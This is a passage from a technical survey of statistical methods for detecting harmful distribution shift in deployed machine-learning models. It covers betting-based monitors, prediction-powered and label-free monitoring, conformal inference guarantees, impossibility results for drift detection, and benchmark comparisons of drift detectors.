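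Since λ is 0 while m is below the limit, the bettor loses nothing during a long good period. But m is a running average, so after a change she may wait a long time before she bets. For a constant bet, Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that grows in proportion to the length of the good period. They shorten the wait with a sliding window. The false-alarm bound still holds if the window is used only to calculate m and v, because λ still depends only on the past. Calculating the wealth itself from recent losses alone would invalidate the bound.

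Their main experiment monitors a filter for unfamiliar images. A classifier trained on photographs of objects and animals rejects an image when its prediction is too uncertain, and the threshold determines how uncertain is too uncertain. The stream gradually mixes in pictures of house numbers, whose share rises by five points every 200 steps. The loss is 1 if the filter rejects a familiar image or accepts a house number. Timans and colleagues set both the limit and δ to 10% and ran each threshold 50 times, with these results for a window of 50 and one image per step:

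| Monitor | Mean delay in steps | Thresholds with a false-alarm rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Running average without a margin for error | 77 | 71% |
| Betting with the formula above | 349 | 0% |
| Betting based on an empirical Bernstein bound | 833 | 0% |

The running average is a weak baseline because it raises an alarm as soon as the average passes the limit, without allowing for chance. A more informative comparison is between the two monitors with a proof, in which better bets more than halved the delay. With ten images per step, the betting monitor's delay fell to 176 steps, but each step required ten times as many labels.

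The bound of δ applies to each threshold separately. If developers monitor 100 thresholds at 10% each and all of them are within the limit, an average of up to ten may raise false alarms. Developers also have no guarantee if they keep switching to whichever threshold has not yet raised an alarm. A Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds would increase the wealth needed for an alarm from 10 to 1,000, which triples the necessary log-wealth and roughly triples the delay. A threshold without an alarm may still be unsafe, because the monitor may not have gathered enough evidence against it.

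### A few labels and many predictions

Labelling every case is often too expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests the same running-risk null hypothesis as Podkopaev and Ramdas but needs real labels for only a small share of the cases. An auxiliary model, which may be a large language model or the deployed model itself, predicts the other labels. The method uses the real labels to correct for errors in these predictions.

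Suppose the auxiliary model's guesses imply that the deployed model was wrong on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. People label another 100 cases and find 15 errors, but on those same cases the auxiliary model's guesses imply only 10. It evidently overlooks errors, by about five points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. In general the estimate is

η × (guessed loss on unlabelled cases) + (true loss on labelled cases) − η × (guessed loss on labelled cases),

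where each term is an average and η sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses. With η = 0, only the real labels count.

The two guessed terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average however bad the guesses are. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and the monitor can use it in the same kind of bounds as before. The false-alarm probability is again at most δ_S + δ_T. The value of η may change over time as long as it depends only on earlier data.

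The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call assumption-free holds for any auxiliary model, but it requires independent draws, a bounded loss, and labelled cases that come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. The last condition fails if a hospital obtains laboratory results only for patients whose doctors were in doubt. Those patients are harder to diagnose than the rest, so the true losses on them overstate the risk. A monitor that uses only the labels would have the same bias. Developers can prevent it by choosing at random which cases to label, so this assumption is much easier to meet than most.

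The guesses shorten the delay only if they correlate strongly enough with the true errors. They reduce the variance of the estimate but widen its possible range from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], which the bound has to allow for. Suppose the true error rate is 20%, the alarm line is 15%, and each step brings one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. If guessed errors also occur at a rate of 20% and have a correlation of 0.8 with true errors, the variance is lowest at η = 0.75, which cuts it by 60%. With δ_T = 20%, the approximate formula of Zhang and colleagues then gives a delay of 181 steps, compared with 248 for labels alone. The delay is 237 steps at a correlation of 0.5 and 253 at 0.3, where the guesses make the monitor slightly slower than labels alone.

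The measured gains were also modest. In the main experiment with language models, a small model answered multiple-choice questions that became harder after step 200, and its running risk passed the limit at step 280. The monitor with labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered one at about step 500. Stronger auxiliary models led to earlier alarms. With η adapted to past data, the average alarm came at step 509 for a model with three billion parameters and at step 450 for GPT-4.1, the strongest tested. In an image experiment, the prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm about 160 steps after the running risk passed the limit, compared with about 200 for labels alone. Using fifteen unlabelled cases for each labelled one shortened the delay by between a tenth and a third. These figures apply to a total false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a lower permitted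 probability would lengthen all the delays.

### Predicting the errors instead of observing them

A monitor that gets no labels after launch has to infer the model's errors from the inputs. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the deployed model's error on a given input. They rely on the estimator only to give higher values to most of the cases with larger errors, not to predict the size of each error accurately.

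Before launch, the developers use labelled data to choose two cut-offs, one that defines a large true error and one above which the estimator flags a case. They choose the pair that catches the most large errors while ensuring that at most 20% of flagged cases have small errors. After launch, the monitor only counts flags. The null hypothesis is that the running share of cases with large errors never exceeds the source share by more than a tolerance.

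Suppose that 20% of source cases have large errors. The estimator flags 15% of all source cases, of which 12 percentage points are cases with large errors and 3 are false flags, or cases with small errors. After launch, the flagged share rises to 30%. If false flags still make up at most 3% of all cases, at least 27% of cases must have large errors, which is more than the original 20%. The monitor makes this comparison using confidence margins for the source figures and a lower bound on the flagged share that holds at all times.

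The words "at most 3 points" contain the assumption that replaces the labels. At every time after launch, the running share of cases that are flagged but have small errors must not exceed the share in the source data. Amoukou and colleagues prove that the false-alarm probability stays below its limit if this assumption holds, but nobody can check the assumption without labels. Suppose the model did poorly on the few elderly patients in the source data, so the estimator flags elderly patients. If a clinic then takes on many healthy elderly patients and the model diagnoses them correctly, flags become more common without a rise in large errors, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

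Amoukou and colleagues support the assumption with experiments on four tabular datasets. Their estimators explained less than 30% of the variance in the errors, yet after artificial shifts the proportion of flags that were false was almost always below 25%, close to its level before the shifts. This is encouraging but does not quite establish the assumption, because false flags can still become a larger share of all cases. If the share of cases flagged doubles from 15% to 30% and a fifth of the flags remain false, false flags rise from 3% to 6% of all cases, and the assumption fails.

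Such a failure does not necessarily cause a false alarm, because the estimator also misses many large errors. The true share of large errors equals the flagged share, minus the false flags, plus the misses. The bound therefore remains correct if false flags increase by no more than the share of large errors that the estimator misses. A label-free monitor by Schirmer and colleagues, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, relies only on this weaker condition, which still cannot be checked without labels. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, that monitor never raised an alarm during the period studied.

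Comparing against all large errors makes the monitor insensitive. In the example, the flagged share must rise from 15% to more than 23% before an alarm is possible, even without confidence margins. Amoukou and colleagues propose a more sensitive version, which compares the result with the 12% of source cases that were flagged and had large errors. It can react as soon as the flagged share exceeds 15%, but it tests a different null hypothesis, that the share of *flagged* large errors has not risen. If large errors move from cases the estimator misses to cases it flags, this version may raise an alarm even though the total share of large errors has not changed. The main experiments use the more sensitive version.

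The largest of these experiments uses US census records. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate model for each state on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states over five years. Their monitor, which counts flags, detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On average, its alarms came about 430 cases after the shift. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, when given the estimated errors directly, detected only 1% of the harmful shifts, and 19% of its alarms were false.

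The theorem also does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any harmful changes. If a new strain of influenza changes what the symptoms indicate but not how often they occur, the flagged share stays the same while the errors increase. The next section gives the proof that some changes of this kind are undetectable without labels.

### Disagreement among plausible models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a different substitute for labels, which is disagreement among models that fit the training data about equally well. These models mostly agree on familiar inputs because the training data constrain their predictions there. If they disagree on new inputs, the training data do not determine the right answers for those inputs, and the deployed model's accuracy is in doubt.

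D3M trains a network whose last layer represents a probability distribution over classifiers. The deployed model is the average of this distribution. To check a batch of inputs, the monitor draws many sets of predictions from the distribution, measures how often each set differs from the deployed model's predictions, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. Before launch, the developers repeat this on many batches of held-out data to get a set of reference rates. After launch, the monitor raises an alarm when a batch's rate reaches the top fraction α of the reference rates. It needs neither labels nor the training data at this stage, which is useful where privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

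D3M relies on the unverifiable assumption that the correct label for any given input has not changed, which rules out concept drift. If the correct labelling rule is also one of the models under consideration, a rise in the deployed model's error implies that it disagrees more with at least one model that fits the training data, namely the correct rule.

The converse, that more disagreement implies more error, matters more for false alarms because disagreement can increase while the deployed model remains right. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which the converse holds. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how much the shift can change the probability of any event and ε is the error rate allowed on the training distribution. But disagreement on an input is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. Unless κ and ε are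 both zero, no shift can satisfy the condition, and the result gives no assurance that an alarm means a loss of accuracy.

The theorem on false alarms shows that the false-positive rate stays close to α or below it if the greatest disagreement is lower after launch than before and the samples are large enough. The theorem defines a harmful shift by disagreement rather than by error. It also applies to an idealised algorithm that searches all models with low training error, whereas D3M samples from an approximate distribution.

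This rate applies to one batch, so D3M as published is an ordinary repeated test. Using it to monitor a model indefinitely would require a correction for the repeated testing.

D3M's ability to detect harmful shifts varied greatly between datasets. With 50 unlabelled inputs per batch and α = 10%, it detected 99% of the shifts between hospitals in images of lymph-node tissue, 74% in a set of everyday photographs, and 69% in a small dataset on heart disease. With 20 inputs, its detection rate on the heart disease data was 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 points over ten runs, so the result depended heavily on the random seed. Nguyen and colleagues also monitored a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. The model, trained on data from before 2018, lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to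 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

### Reweighting for an expected shift in the inputs

Developers sometimes expect the inputs to change and want an alarm only if something else changes too. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal test martingales for this purpose. An ordinary conformal p-value counts all scores equally, but WATCH weights each score, in the simplest case by its input's probability under the new distribution divided by that input's probability under the old one.

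Suppose a clinic's reference data contain 80 young patients and 20 elderly ones, and the model's error is larger for every elderly patient than for any young one. After a retirement home opens nearby, half of the new patients are elderly. Each young reference patient then has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each elderly one has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A new elderly patient has an error larger than those of ten elderly reference patients and smaller than those of the other ten. The ordinary p-value is about 0.1, because ten of the 101 errors, counting the new one, are larger. The weighted p-value is about 0.25, because those ten errors have a combined weight of 25 out of a total of 102.5.

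With ordinary p-values, half of the new patients fall into roughly the lowest fifth of the range, so the bettor's wealth soon grows even though the model is as accurate as ever for each age group. With weighted p-values, elderly patients fill the lower half of the range and young patients fill the upper half. Each half contains half of the patients, so the p-values are uniform again and the bettor has no advantage. If the model then starts to make larger errors on elderly patients than before, their p-values cluster near 0 and the bettor's wealth grows. WATCH is also meant to raise an alarm when inputs shift so far that the reference data contain hardly any similar cases, because reweighting cannot make up for missing cases.

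The false-alarm bound is guaranteed only if the stream has changed in exactly the way the weights describe. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, for instance with a classifier that learns to tell old inputs from new ones. If the estimate is slightly off, the p-values are not quite uniform, and a bettor can exploit the pattern indefinitely, as with a fixed reference sample. Suppose 60% of the new patients are elderly, but the weights assume 50%. Then 60% of the p-values fall into the lower half, and a bettor who knows this reaches a wealth of 20 after about 150 patients. The developers would call the resulting alarm false because the model has not become worse for any patient, but Ville's inequality does not bound the probability of such alarms. Experiments on safety classifiers, described later, include a case where estimated weights failed.

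The table compares the monitors. All need labelled data before launch except the one by Timans and colleagues, whose limit the user can set to any number.

| Method | Labels needed after launch | Assumptions behind the false-alarm bound | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Every case, possibly late | Bounded loss, independent cases | The average risk since launch exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance |
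| Timans and colleagues | Every case | Bounded loss, bets fixed in advance | At some step, the expected loss given the past exceeded the limit |
| Prediction-powered monitoring, Zhang and colleagues | A random sample | Bounded loss, independent cases, labelled and unlabelled cases from the same distribution | The average risk since launch exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance |
| Error estimator, Amoukou and colleagues | None | Independent cases, no more flagged cases with small errors than in the source data | Large errors have become more common, or in the sensitive version, flagged large errors have |
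| D3M, Nguyen and colleagues | None | Unchanged correct labels and large samples, for an idealised algorithm and one batch at a time | Plausible models disagree more on this batch than on the reference data |
| WATCH, Prinster and colleagues | Every case, if the score is an error | Correct weights for the shift in the inputs | The stream has changed in a way the weights do not describe, or the weights are wrong |

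## Guarantees for arbitrary data, and changes no monitor can detect

Every false-alarm bound so far relies on an assumption about the data, such as exchangeability or a limit on the expected loss. Some guarantees hold for every possible sequence, even one that an opponent chooses to make the model fail. These guarantees are useful, but they don't show whether anything has changed.

### Adaptive conformal inference

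Many models predict a set of possible answers, for example that a shop will sell between 30 and 50 loaves. Conformal prediction makes the set just large enough to have covered, say, 90% of earlier cases. The set then misses the true answer about 10% of the time if the data are exchangeable, but the miss rate can be anything if the data drift.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the sets after every case. Let α be the target miss rate, α_t the nominal rate that determines the size of set t, and err_t 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The update is

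α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The paper's experiments use a step size γ of 0.005. With a target miss rate of 10%, a miss then lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. When α_t is below 0, the set includes every possible answer, and when it is above 1, the set is empty.

The proof takes a few lines. An all-inclusive set cannot miss, so α_t rises whenever it is below 0. An empty set always misses, so α_t falls whenever it is above 1. No step is longer than γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the updates for T cases are added up, the intermediate values cancel:

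α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ × (αT − number of misses).

The left side is bounded, so the number of misses stays within a fixed distance of αT. If α_1 is 10%, the number of misses exceeds αT by at most 21 and falls short by at most 181. After 10,000 cases, the miss rate is therefore between 8.2% and 10.2%. The argument does not use probability, so it holds for any sequence.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. They plotted results for four of twelve stocks, which they chose because a fixed α had clearly failed on them. On these, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than chance would explain. The fixed-α method failed badly on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis.

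### Why good coverage says little about the model

The guarantee holds even when the model is useless. Suppose a shop's sales grow every day, the model always predicts zero, and each set is based on all earlier errors. Every new error is larger than all previous ones, so every finite set misses. After 23 misses in a row, α_t falls below 0 and the method starts issuing all-inclusive sets. It soon settles into a cycle of nine all-inclusive sets and one miss, which gives exactly 90% coverage.

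A method can even meet its coverage target while ignoring the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes as a baseline a "trivial predictor" that rotates in a fixed pattern between sets that contain every possible outcome and empty sets. For a 90% target, nine in every ten sets contain every outcome. Researchers therefore also need to report set sizes and coverage over short periods, as *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) does for windows of 100 cases.

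The correction also disturbs the prediction sets when the data have not shifted. If every set had a 10% chance of missing, independently of the others, the number of misses in a million cases would have a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference never allows more than 21 misses above the expected 100,000, so its sets must keep departing from that 10% chance. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove when such departures are unavoidable. They require the miss rate to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target on every sequence of length T. They then add up how far each set's chance of a miss, given the past, is from the target when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

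For β up to ½, the best possible total grows like √T, as it does for ordinary conformal prediction. For larger β it grows like T^β. A constant step size corresponds to β = 1, where the average deviation per case never shrinks to zero. So α_t keeps moving even when the stream is stable, and its movement alone is not evidence of drift.

### The same errors can drive a correction or an alarm

Timans and colleagues compare their betting monitor with rolling risk control, which extends adaptive conformal inference to other bounded losses. Both methods accumulate the differences between observed losses and a limit. The monitor raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, while rolling risk control uses that evidence to adjust the next prediction set.

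Using the corrected errors for both purposes weakens the alarm. Suppose a change doubles the chance of a miss at every setting, so sets with α_t = 10% now miss 20% of the time. Without a correction, the bettor with payoffs of 2 and 8/9 reaches a wealth of 20 after about 67 cases. With the correction, α_t falls towards 5%, where the miss rate is 10% again. This adjustment takes about (0.10 − 0.05)/0.005 = 10 extra misses. The bettor's average log-wealth peaks after some 80 cases, at the equivalent of a wealth of 4.6, and then declines. She will often fail to detect a change that she would almost certainly have detected without the correction.

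Developers can avoid this by also recording whether the uncorrected set would have covered each answer, which requires no extra labels. The monitor then tracks the uncorrected sets' errors, while users still receive the corrected sets. The coverage guarantee applies only to the corrected sets, and it holds regardless of whether or how often the data have changed.

### A forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated

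Similar guarantees exist for probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. Matching only the overall average is easy, even if she knows nothing about the weather. She forecasts 0% whenever her past forecasts add up to more than the number of rainy days so far, and 100% otherwise. The two totals then never differ by more than one day.

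Calibration at every forecast value is harder. An opponent who chooses the weather after seeing the forecast can prevent it by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can still succeed if she picks her forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know her method and all her past forecasts, but not today's random draw.

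Foster and Vohra's later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game with a fixed number of days, played against an opponent who chooses the weather. The forecaster may use only the values 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. If the opponent has to announce his plan, which may be random, she can calculate the probability of rain for each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over a long enough period, her expected calibration score, the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies, is then at most 1/k. By the minimax theorem for finite two-player games, she also has a random strategy that achieves the same bound without knowing the plan.

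Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, extend the result to many other forms of calibration, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T on every sequence. Their forecaster does not need to randomise, because they replace the sharp boundaries between forecast values with smooth ones. They use the method to recalibrate existing models, which helps users but removes the evidence that a calibration monitor depends on.

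### Most tests of forecasts have the same weakness

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the argument from calibration to a broad class of tests. Each test must reach a verdict after a finite number of days and, whatever process produces the weather, must have probability at least 1 − ε of passing anyone who announces the true probabilities. Sandroni proved that someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with probability 1 − ε on every sequence. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this, as Foster and Vohra explain, because a random choice among such tests is itself a test of this kind.

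The result also applies to betting. Suppose a bettor who distrusts extreme forecasts bets on rain when the forecast is below 50% and against it when the forecast is above 50%, with stakes that shrink to zero as the forecast approaches 50%. A forecaster who knows this always says 50%, and the bettor never wins anything. More generally, if the stake varies continuously with the forecast, either some forecast makes the stake zero or the bettor always backs the same side. In the second case, the forecaster can declare that side certain, so the bettor cannot win. Vovk and Shafer (2005) show in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* that even if the stakes jump, a forecaster who randomises and knows the bettor's strategy can almost surely keep her from becoming infinitely rich.

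A frozen model does not adapt to its monitor, so a calibration monitor such as Farran's can still detect a change in its calibration. If the model is recalibrated online, its forecasts may pass every calibration check even when the data change completely and the forecasts become useless. A frozen model can also be calibrated but useless. For example, if a sensor fails and the model forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days, its calibration is perfect. A measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score, would reveal the loss of accuracy.

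These theorems concern tests that use only the forecasts and the outcomes. A monitor that compares the data with a fixed reference, using a frozen scoring rule, is outside their scope because the forecaster cannot influence what it sees. Later work identified several other ways out:

- **A second forecaster.** Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that can identify, within a fixed time, which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. Developers can similarly compare a deployed model with a retrained one. If neither forecaster knows the truth, however, both may still be able to pass a comparative test.
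- **Forecasts for events that did not happen.** Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, point out that tests which an ignorant forecaster cannot pass do exist, but must use predictions for hypothetical histories. Developers can run a model on such histories, although Foster and Vohra warn that exposing an ignorant forecaster may take extremely long.
- **A restricted class of processes.** Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, construct a test that works if the data are exchangeable, but it needs an infinite sequence. They also prove that an ignorant forecaster can still pass any finite test that reliably passes a correct one, so their construction does not help a monitor that must decide in finite time.
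- **Limited computing power.** Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving a hard computational problem, in this case factoring large numbers.

### Concept drift can be invisible without labels

Without labels, some changes are undetectable even for a frozen model. Suppose a clinic's model predicts influenza for every patient with a cough and for nobody else, and a new strain reverses the meaning of the symptom:

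| Patients | Share of all patients | Have influenza before the change | Have influenza after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a cough | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Without a cough | 50% | 10% | 90% |

The model's error rate jumps from 10% to 90%, but its inputs have the same distribution as before. So do its predictions and confidence scores, because the model calculates them from the inputs.

The general argument is just as short. A monitor without labels decides on the basis of the inputs and anything calculated from them. If P(Y | X) changes but the distribution of the input stream does not, the monitor's decisions also have the same distribution as before. Therefore

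P(alarm if the labels change) = P(alarm if nothing changes) ≤ α.

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm probability flags this change with a probability of at most 5%, and only by chance. More data, a larger model or a better statistic cannot raise this limit.

Detection becomes possible if developers assume a link between inputs and labels, such as pure covariate shift, where P(Y | X) stays fixed. If a model errs on 5% of young patients and 20% of elderly ones, and the elderly share rises from 20% to 50%, its overall error rate rises from 8% to 12.5%. The reference data must contain enough patients from each age group to estimate those two rates.

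Under pure label shift, P(X | Y) is fixed, so we can infer from the inputs how common each label is. In the earlier example, 80% of influenza patients and 10% of others have a fever. If a share f of all patients has a fever, the share with influenza is (f − 0.1)/0.7. When f rises from 13.5% to 31%, the influenza share must have risen from 5% to 30%. This works only because fever is more common among influenza patients; if it were equally common in both groups, f would stay the same however many patients had influenza.

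Unlabelled data cannot show which assumption is right, because the same rise in fever could come from a different illness. This is also why the disagreement monitors and error estimators described earlier need assumptions. A few random labels are enough to detect a drastic change without these assumptions. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 90%. A bettor who knows both rates multiplies her wealth by 9 after each error and divides it by 9 after each correct answer. Her wealth passes 20 once she has seen two more errors than correct answers, which takes 2.5 labels on average. If the clinic tests a random 1% of its patients, collecting those labels takes about 250 patients.

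### When normal behaviour is too varied to recognise a change

Even a monitor with every label has to distinguish a change from normal variation. Errors often cluster in time, so exchangeability is too strong an assumption for many streams. A much weaker assumption is that the process is stationary and ergodic. In a stationary process, the probability of any pattern does not depend on when the recording begins. In an ergodic process, the frequency of each pattern in a single long recording converges to a fixed number.

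The most basic question about drift is whether two sequences come from the same process. Ryabko (2008), in *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, proved that assuming only stationarity and ergodicity is too weak to answer it. Even for two independent binary sequences, no test has a probability of being correct that approaches 1 for all such processes as the sequences grow. The same is true for the smaller class of B-processes, which Markov processes with finite memory can approximate arbitrarily closely in a strong sense.

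The proof takes any given test and constructs a process on which it fails. It begins with a process that produces only 1s. Given two sequences from this process, the test must eventually answer "same" with high probability, say by step 1,000. Ryabko then makes two variants that remain indistinguishable past that step, after which one sometimes produces 0s and the other continues with only 1s. Because the variants are different processes, the test must eventually answer "different", say by step 50,000.

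Ryabko next combines the variants into a single process, which picks one at random and follows it until a much later reset. Two independent recordings of this process follow different variants about half the time, and the test then wrongly outputs "different" at step 50,000. It must later return to "same", since both recordings come from the same process. Ryabko repeats the construction on ever longer time scales. The limit is a B-process on which the test's average output never converges.

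Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for three years and then 20% for three months. The process may have changed, or it may always have had rare bad spells of this length. Without a limit on how long normal spells can last, no amount of past data can show which is true.

Some related questions can be answered. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, measures the distance between two processes by comparing how often every finite pattern occurs in each. Estimates of this distance converge to the right value, but they can do so arbitrarily slowly, so a small estimated distance may reflect either a real difference or too little data. Comparing two distances avoids this problem, because with enough data the larger distance will also have the larger estimate.

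| Question about stationary ergodic processes | Can a method get it right in the long run? |
|---|---|
| Do two sequences come from the same process? | No |
| Does a recording contain a change? | No |
| If it contains exactly one change, roughly where is it? | Yes |
| Is a third sequence's process closer to that of the first or the second? | Yes, unless the distances are equal |
| Are the observations independent draws from one distribution? | Yes |

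### Prediction is easier than detection

Universal prediction is possible for the same processes if success means a low *average* loss. For binary data, a forecaster can use a weighted mixture of Markov models of every memory length. After n predictions, her total regret against the best model of any fixed length grows only logarithmically in n, so her average regret tends to zero. Models with longer memories approximate any stationary process increasingly well, so her average excess loss over someone who knows the process also tends to zero.

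This does not contradict Ryabko's theorem, because the forecaster can still be badly wrong at increasingly rare moments. For stationary ergodic processes in general, no method's forecasts become accurate at *every* step, and the main idea of Ryabko's proof comes from the proof of that result. A detector has to give a definite answer, so it cannot offset a mistake by averaging it with correct answers. A universal predictor may therefore serve users well through a bad period without revealing whether the period reflects drift.

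### What a known mixing rate adds

Detecting a change requires a limit on how slowly observed frequencies converge to the true ones. Such limits are standard for independent data. For example, after 10,000 binary observations, the observed frequency is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence.

A known mixing rate provides a similar limit for dependent data. The mixing coefficient β(a) measures how much dependence remains between observations at least a steps apart. If developers know that β(a) is at most 2^(−a), they can keep every twentieth of the 10,000 observations and treat those 500 as independent. This adds at most 499 × 2^(−20), or about 0.05 percentage points, to the probability of an error. The margin widens from 1.4 to 6.1 points, but it is valid, so two samples whose margins do not overlap provide evidence of a change. If developers don't know the rate,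 they can't be certain that any spacing is wide enough.

Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) report in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* that ordinary conformal prediction sets lose little coverage on stationary data whose dependence fades quickly. That result concerns the probability that a set misses the true value at a single time, so it does not protect a conformal test martingale, whose wealth can grow from a slight dependence over thousands of steps.

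Developers also have to justify the mixing rate. Ryabko notes that mixing assumptions cannot be verified against the general alternative of a stationary process and are hard to judge informally. Independence is often easier to judge because it can follow from how the data arise, as when each case is drawn at random from a large population.

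## Experiments in which the true change is known

When researchers introduce the change themselves, they can count a monitor's false alarms and misses. It is harder to know how well these counts apply to other data, and recent benchmarks report sharply different results for the same detectors.

### Eight detectors on 10,000 streams

Farran compared PITMonitor, which has a proven bound on its false-alarm probability, with seven detectors from river, a Python library for streaming data. Farran first trained a neural network to predict a number from simulated inputs, then ran 10,000 trials, each with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. The change took three forms. An abrupt change altered the whole relation between inputs and outcome at once, a gradual one mixed old and new data for 500 observations, and a local one affected a region of the input space that grew in three steps.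 PITMonitor ran at α = 5%, and the other detectors ran at their library defaults.

| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Mean delay, abrupt | Mean delay, gradual | Mean delay, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 15 | 46 | 586 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 344 | 562 | 1,759 |
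| KSWIN | 97.1% | 16 | 172 | 656 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

The two HDDM detectors use Hoeffding's inequality to compare averages of the errors, EDDM is a variant of DDM that tracks the gaps between errors, and KSWIN applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a sliding window. For abrupt and gradual changes, the detectors caught the change in almost every run that reached it without a false alarm. The detection rates, such as 96.2% for PITMonitor and 99.1% for ADWIN, are therefore 100% minus the false-alarm rates. The local change was harder to detect. DDM missed it in 69% of all runs and HDDM_A in 41.5%, while PITMonitor and ADWIN almost never missed it.

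ADWIN beat PITMonitor on every measure, even though ADWIN's false-alarm bound covers only one window at a time. This is partly because the horizon was short. If ADWIN kept raising false alarms at the same rate, about 60% of streams would have one within 250,000 observations. PITMonitor's 5% limit, by contrast, holds for an endless stream. Most of its false alarms come early because it gives 90% of its capital to the first nine starting times. It had used 3.8 of the 5 percentage points by the time of the change, which leaves only about 1.2 for the rest of the stream. The guarantee also lengthens PITMonitor's delay, because bets that start late get only a tiny share of the capital.

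The changes also suited ADWIN, which monitors the mean of the prediction errors for shifts. By default, river's ADWIN tests only once every 32 observations, and its first test after the change comes at the 28th new observation. A mean delay of 27 for both abrupt and gradual changes suggests that ADWIN almost always raised the alarm at that first test, so these changes were not hard to detect. Farran did not include a change that leaves the size of the errors the same but makes the model overconfident or underconfident, which is the kind of change PITMonitor is designed to detect.

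The default settings put some of the other detectors at a disadvantage. DDM, EDDM and the two HDDM detectors need each prediction to be marked right or wrong. Farran counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded the median error on the training data, so the model was "wrong" about half the time even before the change. DDM was designed for classifiers, which usually err much less often. The streams were also stationary until the change, so none of the detectors was tested on ordinary seasonal variation.

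### The same detectors on other streams

In *What Changed?*, Page-Hinkley raised false alarms in 13% of runs at default settings, compared with 99.6% in Farran's benchmark. The other two detectors had higher rates than in Farran's benchmark, with ADWIN at 18% instead of 0.9% and DDM at 65% instead of 9.2%. The runs in *What Changed?* were longer, with the change at the 10,000th observation or not at all, and the detectors received a classifier's errors. Page-Hinkley adds up deviations from the mean and compares the total with a fixed threshold. The same threshold can be high for errors coded as 0 or 1 and far too low for residuals measured in larger units.

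In *What Changed?*, ADWIN also missed 60% of the changes in one family of streams, where a model that never adapted lost only about five percentage points of accuracy. Its near-perfect detection in Farran's benchmark evidently depended on the size of the change.

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) give a third ranking, based on running ten detectors at default settings on 16 datasets. Page-Hinkley and DDM were among the detectors with the fewest false alarms, and ADWIN was among those with more. Unlike Farran, Iovine and colleagues measured false alarms as a share of all alarms and ignored repeated alarms for the same change. No detector was best on every measure, and gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones.

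These experiments also show how much a detector's behaviour depends on the model it monitors. On one artificial stream with gradual changes, DDM averaged 238,456 observations between false alarms when monitoring a naive Bayes classifier and 1,408 when monitoring a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. But it also missed more of the changes with naive Bayes (70%) than with the tree (40%).

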